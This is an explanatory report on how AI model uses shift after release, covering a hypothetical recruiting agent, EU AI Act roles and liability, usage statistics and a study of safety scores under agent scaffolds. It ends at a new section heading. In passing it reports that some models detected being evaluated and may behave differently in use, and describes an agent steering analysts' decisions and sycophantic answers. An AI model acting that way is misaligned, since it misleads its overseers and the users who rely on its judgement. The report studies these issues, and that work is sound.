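# How the uses of an AI model change after release, and who is answerable for them

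## What changes after a model is released, and who is involved?

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a change of use is a shift after a model's release in what people use it for, who uses it, or how much freedom it has to act. Such shifts are common because the companies that train large AI models sell access to them or publish them for download, and other firms build them into products such as customer-service agents, coding assistants and tools that sort job applications. The training company runs its tests before most of this happens. This raises the technical question of how far the test results still hold once the model is doing other work, and the legal question of who is answerable if that work hurts somebody.

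### A recruiting agent, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a developer (the organisation that trains the original model) tests how well its new large language model answers questions and writes code, and whether it refuses requests for help with weapons or fraud. Satisfied with the results, the developer releases the model as a chat service. It also lets other businesses send requests to the model from their own software through an API (application programming interface).

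People often don't distinguish between "model" and "system" when they talk about such a release. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers, standards and regulations and finds no consistent line between the two. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and its architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface for inputs and outputs and whatever else connects them. By this definition, the system includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), the documents that the software looks up while answering, and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Filters that block bad answers are harder to classify, because some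 contain trained parameters of their own.

A software firm now buys access and builds a recruiting agent. It writes a scaffold, which is software around a model that splits up tasks, calls tools or runs the model repeatedly. The most basic form, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), is a loop: the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and starts again. In the recruiting agent the loop opens an application, has the model compare it with the job advertisement, saves a score and moves on to the next file. (Engineers increasingly write "harness" for this whole surrounding layer. Some keep "scaffold" for the parts that they assemble before the model runs, though in practice the two are hard to separate.)

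The firm also fine-tunes the model through the developer's service. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, in this case several thousand old applications, each marked with the hiring decision. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 ways of adapting an existing model and point out that people use "fine-tuning" to mean updating every parameter, updating only some layers, or training a small add-on called an adapter. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model because they contain trained parameters and do nothing on their own. The software firm is a modifier, the term for anyone other than the developer who fine-tunes a model, builds a scaffold around it or gives it a new purpose.

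A haulage company subscribes to the agent and uses it to rank applicants for a dispatcher's job. That makes the company a deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its own work or offers it to its staff or customers. The recruiter who operates the agent is the user. For the first month, the recruiter reads every application and treats the ranking as a second opinion. Then applications pile up, and the recruiter opens only the top twenty. One well-qualified applicant, who had spent two years caring for a parent, is ranked sixty-first because the software firm's data contained old hiring decisions that disfavoured people with gaps in their work history, and nobody reads the application. The applicant loses a fair chance at the job without having used the system or agreed to anything with the developer or the software firm.

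*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides this chain differently, into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. In this report, "modifier" covers both the fine-tuner and the integrator. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, also uses the term "provider", defined in *Article 3* on the European Commission's website. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts a system into service under its own name. The developer can be the provider of the model while the software firm is the provider of the agent.

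### Changes to the model, the software and the use

Several things changed between the developer's tests and the unread application, and people often run them together.

The model changed when the software firm fine-tuned it. A developer can also change a model, or the settings under which it runs, while its customers do nothing. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, built a mock venture-capital tool in which models from five companies decided whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Within each study the pitch stayed fixed and the founders differed only in name and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026. By the second round, the companies had retired two of the four models tested in the first and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias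 was significantly different. For instance, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. An investment fund relying on that model would have been affected without changing anything itself. The figures are for investing rather than hiring, so they don't apply to the haulage company, but any business that rents a model by name faces the same risk. The notice that companies promise before such changes ranges from none to six months.

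When the firm put a chat model inside a loop, it changed the software around the model. Such changes can affect results considerably even when the weights stay identical. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. These scores measure ability, so they don't show whether safety findings change as much. Smaller edits matter too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that rewriting a prompt template or refreshing the documents that the system searches can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to the surrounding application's code.

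Only the use changed when the recruiter stopped reading past the top twenty. The weights, scaffold and settings stayed the same, but the agent went from advising on rejections to making them. *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article in the legal press, describes a starker case, also invented, in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications and someone at a company starts screening CVs with it anyway. The haulage company's recruiter could likewise have bypassed the software firm by pasting sixty CVs into an ordinary chat window. An engineer who compared the product before and after would find no difference. Only records of what people typed, or a conversation with the recruiter, would reveal the change.

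All three differ from data drift, the loss of accuracy that sets in when a model's inputs change. Let x be an application and y the correct judgement of it. The pairs that the model learned from follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), and either factor can change. Covariate shift, which is what most people mean by data drift, changes P(x) but not P(y | x). For example, applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, so the CVs look different, but the qualities of a good dispatcher stay the same. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, as when the company automates its route planning and skills that mattered last year stop mattering. Afdideh and colleagues note that software can often detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but repairing concept drift typically requires newly labelled examples, which are expensive.

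With data drift the task stays the same and the world supplies different material. With a change of use, somebody gives the model another task or trusts it further with the old one. The two can occur together, since a new task usually brings new inputs, and a drift alarm would not tell the software firm which of them had happened. In the haulage company's case there would be no alarm at all. The applications looked the same before and after the recruiter stopped reading them. (The vocabulary doesn't help: Facchini uses "version drift" for a company altering how it serves a model under an unchanged name, which is a change to the settings and has nothing to do with inputs.)

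### What tests before release can cover

In a pre-release evaluation, a developer or an outside tester tests a model's abilities and safety before it becomes available. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes these evaluations as valuable and now common, but identifies several limits. Testers mostly work in controlled environments, which lack the variety of real interactions. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a test only samples a model's behaviour and can miss rare bad answers. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Companies also often embed models in larger workflows, which benchmarks, the most widespread kind of test, do not currently measure.

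Testers cannot check a general-purpose model against a complete list of its uses, as they could with a lift, because customers keep adding uses after release. The AI Act defines such a model not by a specific purpose but by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and by the variety of systems into which other companies can integrate it. Testers can still look for abilities and tendencies that would matter across many uses, such as whether a model can write working malicious code or whether it treats people differently depending on their names.

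Even a narrow question takes a lot of testing. Facchini made 248,400 calls to study bias in one kind of decision. To do the same for hiring, a developer would have to vary the job, the country, the scoring instructions and the scaffold. The developer still could not have tested the recruiting agent, because the software firm had not yet fine-tuned the model on its old applications. But the open-ended list of possible uses is a weak excuse for skipping hiring entirely, since anyone releasing a capable chat model can guess that people will show it CVs.

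### Intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse

The AI Act defines two kinds of use that a provider can anticipate. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and statements, and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from the system's interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change either definition.

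Both terms apply to systems. A model on its own has no intended purpose in this sense, and the same model can be used in many systems with different purposes. The recruiting agent's intended purpose is to rank applicants, since the software firm sells it for that. If the firm instructs recruiters to read every application, a busy recruiter who reads only the top twenty is misusing the agent, and the firm could have foreseen this.

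The developer's chat service is harder to classify because it is marketed as good for nearly everything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), one line in the terms of service would not keep hiring outside the intended purpose, at least where the provider's other material promotes such uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the intended purpose. ("High-risk" is the Act's category for uses with serious stakes, such as screening job applicants, and the main duties for such uses apply from December 2027.) The guidelines would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the reasoning seems sound, because if small print were enough, providers could avoid legal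 duties by disclaiming the uses that trigger them. The drawback is that a company that sincerely wants its assistant kept out of hiring must make that clear in its advertisements and examples as well as in its terms.

The Act also treats an unforeseen later change as a "substantial modification" if it affects the system's compliance or the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

### Three senses of "answerable"

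Who is answerable for the applicant's rejection depends on who is asking for an explanation. Facchini uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The companies in the hiring case have three such forums: a regulator, a court hearing the applicant's claim, and a business partner with a contract.

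A company's duties to a regulator apply even if no one has been harmed. They include testing a system, documenting it and monitoring how it performs after release. A company that neglects them may face a fine or an order to withdraw its product, but neither compensates anyone the system has harmed.

To get compensation, the applicant would normally have to bring a claim. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take the reasonable care they owed to the injured person. A negligence claim against the software firm would depend on what a careful firm would have done, such as checking its old hiring data for a bias against career gaps. Strict liability is liability for harm without any need to prove carelessness, for example because a defective product caused it. Under strict liability, the applicant would still have to show that the agent caused the harm and that the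 rule covers a lost chance at a job.

Contracts bind the companies to one another. The developer's usage policy may forbid certain uses, and the software firm may have promised the haulage company that the agent works as described, or agreed to cover its losses if somebody sues. The applicant signed none of these agreements. The amended AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or tool inside it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Sun and colleagues accept that companies may divide obligations among themselves by contract, as long as each obligation falls to an identifiable party.

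Different rules can therefore assign responsibility for the same event differently. The haulage company might satisfy its regulator, still owe the applicant compensation, and then recover the money from the software firm under their contract. It is also possible that nobody pays. When many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes difficult to say who is responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. Facchini sees rented models as a clear example, because the business that uses the system has to answer for it while another company controls the model inside.

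Courts have begun to decide who is at fault in such chains. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court placed the fault with the app's makers rather than the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material. The layers were fairly easy to separate in that criminal case, but they are not in the hiring case. There, the bias came from the software firm's data and entered the weights of the developer's model, and the applicant lost the job only because a recruiter had stopped reading.

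## What do usage records show people doing with released models?

Usage records may reveal a shift like the recruiter's, which left the software unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish regular summaries of their records. On both companies' chat services, personal questions have made up a growing share of use, and at work people are handing longer jobs to agents. It is much harder to tell from the records whether any one model has changed.

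Anthropic's series is called the Economic Index. For each edition, AI classifiers match a sample of conversations with the company's Claude models to the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government catalogue. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), the September 2025 edition, covers 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and was the first to include businesses that use Claude through the API. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from November 2025, and *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) uses data from 5 to 12 February 2026. The latest edition covers the spring of 2026.

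*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) traced use of OpenAI's chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Most of the published percentages are shares of messages, so a long conversation counts for more than a short one. OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals, which began with 100,000 messages a month and runs to September 2026 in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026).

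### From work to everyday life

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, according to Gizmodo's account of a study by Chatterji and colleagues. The study found that work messages also grew steadily, but more slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, the balance between work and non-work messages continued in line with past trends, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

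The Economic Index figures for Claude are below. Anthropic began to track API use in August 2025 and personal use in November 2025.

| Data from | Ten commonest tasks, share of Claude.ai | Ten commonest tasks, share of API use | Personal use, share of Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% | – |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% | 42% |

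Some of the rise in personal use on Claude.ai is seasonal. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations over the same three months, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and this raised the combined share of other uses. New users explain part of the rest. Sign-ups increased from around February, and 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores, while long-standing users were more likely to work on AI research and revise manuscripts. Anthropic notes that people who dislike a service leave it, so the habits of those who have stayed a year don't reliably show how newcomers will use it later.

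Some evidence suggests that individuals also try more kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who had held an account for six months had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. That count is cumulative and can only go up, so the finding that the same people sent 50% more messages a day is better evidence of a change in habits.

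Developers cause some of the change themselves by adding features, so customers don't have to invent the new uses. Appel and colleagues report that the share of Claude.ai conversations that involved searching electronic sources grew from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic introduced web search. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), making and analysing images and other media reached 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026.

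Use also differs between the two services. Computing and mathematical tasks make up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai. Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use, while practical guidance, information and writing together account for nearly 80%. Tests weighted to suit one service would fit the other badly, even if their models were equally capable.

### Work that moves out of the chat window

Programmers have been moving from chat to agents. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API, where Claude Code had grown to a large part of the traffic. This shift is one reason the ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of use on Claude.ai. It did not make API use much more concentrated, because Claude Code splits a job into many small calls and the classifier labels them as separate tasks.

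Businesses that use the API tend to hand over whole tasks. The Economic Index counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task and takes the result with little discussion, or only reports back what went wrong. It counts one as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. Appel and colleagues classed 77% of business API use as automated by this definition, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. This share doesn't seem stable, since Anthropic found that automation in the API had fallen sharply by February 2026.

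The kinds of work have changed as well. Office and administrative tasks such as email management and document processing reached 13% of API use in November 2025, up three percentage points from August. Over the next three months, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled. When a firm's software asks the model about a share price every few minutes and acts on the replies, there may be nobody to disregard a poor answer, as a chat user could.

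Use by OpenAI's business customers has shifted in a similar way. Its agent Codex, which started as a coding tool, produced 64% of the text that enterprise customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). Codex's share of tasks may have been smaller, because agents write more per task than chatbots do. Between February and the summer, Codex's weekly users grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in recruiting, compared with fivefold in engineering. Those multiples depend on how few lawyers and recruiters used Codex at the start, which OpenAI's summary doesn't give. Even so, a tool built for programmers is spreading quickly in recruiting, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk.

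People also use chatbots for work outside their own occupation. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from US users and excluded generic work such as scheduling and summarising. Of the remaining messages, 43.5% concerned tasks from another occupation. The share was 69% among human resources staff and 56% among legal workers. These messages made up 16.8% of all work messages. One of OpenAI's examples is a small-business owner who reviews a contract without a lawyer. People are probably less able to spot mistakes outside their own field, so a model's error rate could matter more in these conversations than in the ones its developer had in mind.

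### Health and emotional support

Neither company's published figures give a clear share for health questions or emotional support, but the latest edition of Anthropic's Economic Index shows when people turn to Claude for them. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and emotional support, medical questions and investment advice are among the subjects whose share grows. Requests for sleep advice peak at about 5 a.m.

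In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression, the category that includes personal reflection, was a relatively small part of use. Gizmodo contrasted this with a finding from the advocacy group Common Sense Media that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships, and with another study in which about half of adult users had sought psychological support from a chatbot within a year. These results can all be true, because the surveys count people while usage records count messages. If someone sends a thousand messages in a year and one is about a panic attack, a survey would count them as having sought support, but that message would be only 0.1 percent of their usage record. The OpenAI study also excluded users under 18, so it couldn't have measured the teenage use that Common Sense Media reported.

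Readers of OpenAI's public Signals tables cannot tell a rise in medical questions from a rise in homework help, because both are counted as "practical guidance". According to the data notes OpenAI publishes with Signals, that category covers health, fitness, beauty and self-care as well as tutoring and creative ideas. OpenAI also groups relationships and personal reflection with greetings and games, under "self-expression". It does report that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing workplace tasks in early 2026, but that is a very different use from patients asking about their symptoms.

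### How much people leave to agents

People can give an agent more or less freedom while the task stays the same. In Anthropic's study of autonomy in Claude Code, which the wiki jc-aiwiki summarises, half of all turns (stretches of work between one instruction and the next) lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This growth was smooth. Better models should have caused jumps when Anthropic released them, so the smooth growth suggests that people were learning to trust the agent with more. Experienced users also gave it more freedom than new users, who let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions.

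API customers appear to have kept more checks in place. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post on the same study, reports that 80% of the actions agents took through tools had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had some human involvement.

How much a model decides for itself depends partly on the product people use it through. For the latest Economic Index, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kind of task. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran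 on Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, so it is not fully explained by Claude Code users choosing the most capable models more often.

Developers can also increase autonomy by changing a default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that from 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans start in a mode that lets the agent continue without asking about every step. Enterprise and API customers still have to opt in. Records from after that date will probably show users granting more freedom than before, but some of those users will only have left the setting unchanged.

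OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports the size of the tasks that people delegate to Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and OpenAI treats them as rough. The percentages include anyone who made even one such request, so they don't show how much of people's ordinary work with Codex is that long.

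It is less clear who makes the decisions in these sessions. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan, according to *40万次Claude Code真实对话分析* (2026) from the Chinese news site Huxiu. But in a randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with an agent that the researchers had set to favour a randomly chosen option. The analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Because it was chosen at random, the agent's better judgement can't explain their agreement. Someone reading the session records would still have attributed many of those decisions to the analysts.

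### Why the records say little about any one model

The Economic Index tracks the use of a service whose models, features and users change between editions. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% in the first edition to 39% in August 2025, then fell to 32% three months later. Appel and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the rise, better models and growing confidence among users, and noted that the user base had also changed. Anthropic suggested that the share fell because new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. The totals don't show which of these explanations are right.

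The way usage is measured also changes. Appel and colleagues classified the August 2025 conversations with a newer model than before and counted 49% as automated. When they used the older model on the same conversations, they counted 45%. The upward trend appeared with both models, but the level depended on which one they used. The latest edition also samples conversations continuously, while earlier ones sampled a single week.

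Usage records count the tasks people bring to a model, and those tasks vary, so the records are decent evidence that use is changing but poor evidence about the model's behaviour. Testing whether a particular model has drifted requires repeating the same task, as Facchini did by sending the same startup pitch a year apart.

Usage records also leave out a lot of use. Signals covers accounts that individuals manage, which excludes ChatGPT's enterprise customers and Codex. The data also exclude people who opted out of having their conversations used for training, according to the first Signals report (OpenAI, 2026). These gaps can distort trends. If a programmer moves from ChatGPT to Codex, the personal share of the remaining ChatGPT messages rises even if nobody asks more personal questions. OpenAI thinks Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Anthropic's API figures cover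 only direct traffic, so they exclude companies that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

Both companies publishing these analyses have a commercial interest in looking useful, and they choose the questions and the categories. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that published analyses often answer the lab's questions instead of an outside researcher's, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic still collected the data.

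There is less evidence from outside the companies. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2025), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing data from over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They inferred the purpose of a ChatGPT session from the other websites the household visited during it, and concluded that people used ChatGPT more for things like education and job searches than for leisure. The method doesn't depend on OpenAI's cooperation, but it can't show what anyone typed, and the data stop before agents became common. The finding does suggest that use outside paid work isn't necessarily trivial, since a job search can matter a great deal to the person doing it.

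### Comparing what people do with what developers test

Developers report their pre-release evaluations in documents called system cards. These evaluations mostly test abilities and dangers, such as writing malicious code or giving in to a harmful request, while usage records sort conversations by occupation or subject. A test can therefore be compared with usage records only if it covers the same subject and resembles how people use the model.

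Coding agents come closest to having a test that matches their use, but the match is loose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. By that measure, one Claude model managed tasks of nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted under an hour. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic says the numbers aren't comparable because METR's figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs, and its test involves no human interaction or real-world consequences. In practice, Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

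Business automation is the clearest case of a common use without a matching test. Rao and colleagues found that benchmarks do not currently measure models embedded in larger workflows, and much of the API traffic goes to such workflows. For health and emotional support, a test of medical knowledge would cover the subject matter but could miss the circumstances in which people ask for help, such as when a frightened person at 5 a.m. leaves out the one symptom that matters. Requests for recipes and sports results are also common, but the lack of a test for them does little harm.

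A simple calculation can put a number on the mismatch. Suppose that a developer's tests give 60% of their weight to tutoring, 30% to drafting emails and 10% to health questions, and that after release the actual proportions are 30%, 30% and 40%. Write pᵢ for the weight of use i in the tests and qᵢ for its share of real use. The distance between them, which statisticians call total variation distance, is

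D = ½ · Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ · (30% + 0% + 30%) = 30%.

The sum is halved because every point one use gains is lost by another, so adding the differences counts each shift twice. The result means the developer would have to move 30% of the testing weight to match real use. D is 0 when the proportions agree and 100% when the tests cover none of the real uses.

The same formula can compare two periods of use. On Claude.ai, the share of coursework fell by seven percentage points between November 2025 and February 2026 and the share of personal use rose by the same amount, a distance of 7% in three months. On ChatGPT, the change in the non-work share from June 2024 to June 2025 gives a distance of 20%. Neither number measures a gap between use and tests, because the companies don't publish test weights in the same categories.

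D depends heavily on how the categories are drawn. If the developer in the example adopts OpenAI's public headings, tutoring and health questions both count as practical guidance. Both the tests and real use are then 70% practical guidance and 30% writing, so D is zero even though health questions have quadrupled.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ), which Anthropic uses to compare each US state's workforce with the mix of Claude use. In the three-way example, it is about 0.35. It becomes infinite if people use a model for something that had no weight in the tests. This helps reveal omissions, but it happens whether the untested category is recipes or medicine.

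Neither measure includes harm. If hᵢ is the chance that a conversation of type i leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious harms in N conversations is N · Σ qᵢhᵢ. Suppose tutoring, emails and health questions each lead to serious harm once in 100,000 conversations. A million conversations would then lead to an expected ten serious harms under both the old and the new proportions, even though D is 30%.

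Suppose instead that one conversation in a thousand comes from somebody in a mental health crisis, and that one in twenty of those causes serious harm. A million conversations then include a thousand from people in crisis, which lead to 50 cases of serious harm. The other 999,000 lead to about ten. If the tests leave out crises but otherwise match real use exactly, D is only 0.1%, yet the missing conversations account for five sixths of the harm.

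A developer who allocated tests by frequency of use would give crisis conversations a thousandth of the effort. Weighting each use by its frequency times its harm (qᵢhᵢ) would give them most of the effort, but usage records show only the frequency. Estimates of harm have to come from tests, incident reports and studies of what happened to people afterwards, and for a new use there may be none of these yet.

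## Do safety tests of a model still hold once it runs inside an agent?

Most published safety scores come from testing a model on its own, with one prompt and one answer. In an agent, the scaffold controls what the model sees each time it runs. Tests on six models suggest that average safety scores barely change in two common kinds of scaffold and drop in a third. But an individual model's score on a particular test can rise or fall a lot.

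### How three common scaffolds work

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested the same models on the same questions, both in a single direct call and through three scaffolds that follow common designs.

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") adds written reasoning to the basic agent loop. The model writes a thought before each action, such as a search, and uses the result in its next thought. In the hypothetical recruiting agent, the model might write that an application lacks an end date for a job, search the attached references for it, and then score the application. Gringras allowed up to five rounds and three tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search that covered only the prompt.

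In the multi-agent scaffold, one copy of the model drafts an answer and a second copy, with different instructions, criticises it. The critic looks mainly for content that is unsafe, biased, false or sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear). The first copy may then revise its answer once.

In map-reduce, the model first breaks a question into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the original question. A final call, the reducer, uses the original question and the workers' answers to produce the final answer. In the recruiting agent, one worker might add up each applicant's years of experience while another lists driving licences. If an applicant's covering letter explains a two-year gap, the worker adding up the years may never see the explanation.

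### What happened to the safety scores

Gringras used four benchmarks with 2,617 questions in total. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people from different groups, and sometimes the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. In the sycophancy questions, users reveal their views before asking for the model's opinion.

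Six models answered every question in four ways, producing 62,808 answers, and Gringras scored 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded answers were sycophancy responses from the wrong version of Google's Gemini. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting data, which is rare in AI safety research.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. The map-reduce drop of 7.3 percentage points means about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. For the other two scaffolds, Gringras had decided in advance to treat any difference under two points as negligible, and the 90% confidence intervals for both fell inside that margin. This is evidence that their average effect is small, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

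The results for individual models vary more. Changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
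| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Gemini's scores leave out sycophancy, on which the other models did worst, so its 89.6% flatters it.

On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% of the time under map-reduce. Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The two changes differ by 35.6 points but average to a gain of one point. Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. When they mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions, 74.6% of final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they did not. Opus included such details in its sub-questions about twice as often as Llama. This can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek included them even more often and lost only 4.2 points. Gringras also ran the analysis after seeing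 the results.

Averages can also hide opposite changes within one benchmark. On the mix of harmful and harmless requests, map-reduce raised the overall score by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

The critic had a small effect on average, but on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A separate experiment suggests that the critic's instructions were responsible. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and varied how strongly the prompts told the model to look for bias. No model's BBQ score moved by more than four points with minimal instructions, but all six scores fell with aggressive ones, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. The models also answered "unknown" more often when the passage gave the answer. A firm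 that adds a bias checker to its recruiting agent could therefore make the agent worse at reading applications.

### Missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce tended to drop the answer options from the prompts it sent to workers. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them the original question contained markers for answer options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did. The reducer still received the options and had to match the workers' free-form answers to one of them.

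Suppose the question is whether swallowed chewing gum passes through the body or stays in the stomach for seven years. A worker that receives only "How long does gum stay in the stomach?" might repeat the seven-year myth, even if the same model would have rejected it after seeing both options.

To find out how much this mattered, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The share of the loss that this recovered is

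recovery = (S_restored − S_map-reduce) ÷ (S_direct − S_map-reduce),

where S is the number of safe answers. Opus gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 29 of 32, or 91%. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Taken together, the five models regained 103 of the 173 safe answers they had lost, about 60%. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so the experiment changed more than the missing text, and it can't identify what caused the remaining loss.

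The answer format affects scores even when no scaffold splits the question. Gringras rewrote 220 questions so that five models could answer them both as multiple choice and in their own words. The share of safe answers on BBQ rose from 94.3% with options to 99.2% without them. On sycophancy it rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus. Software scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the others, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

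Much of the 7.3-point drop therefore comes from the test's multiple-choice format. Deployed agents seldom answer multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the wrong letter because it never saw the list of options hasn't become more biased or less truthful. But the scaffold failed to pass on information the model needed, and a real product can lose a patient's allergy or the explanation for a gap in a CV in the same way. In this case the missing information was the question's content, since terms from the benchmark's instructions reached every worker.

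Showing workers the original question may be a simple remedy. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a version of map-reduce that does this. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. The sample is small, but the difference is large and fits the explanation.

### The same model in a chat window

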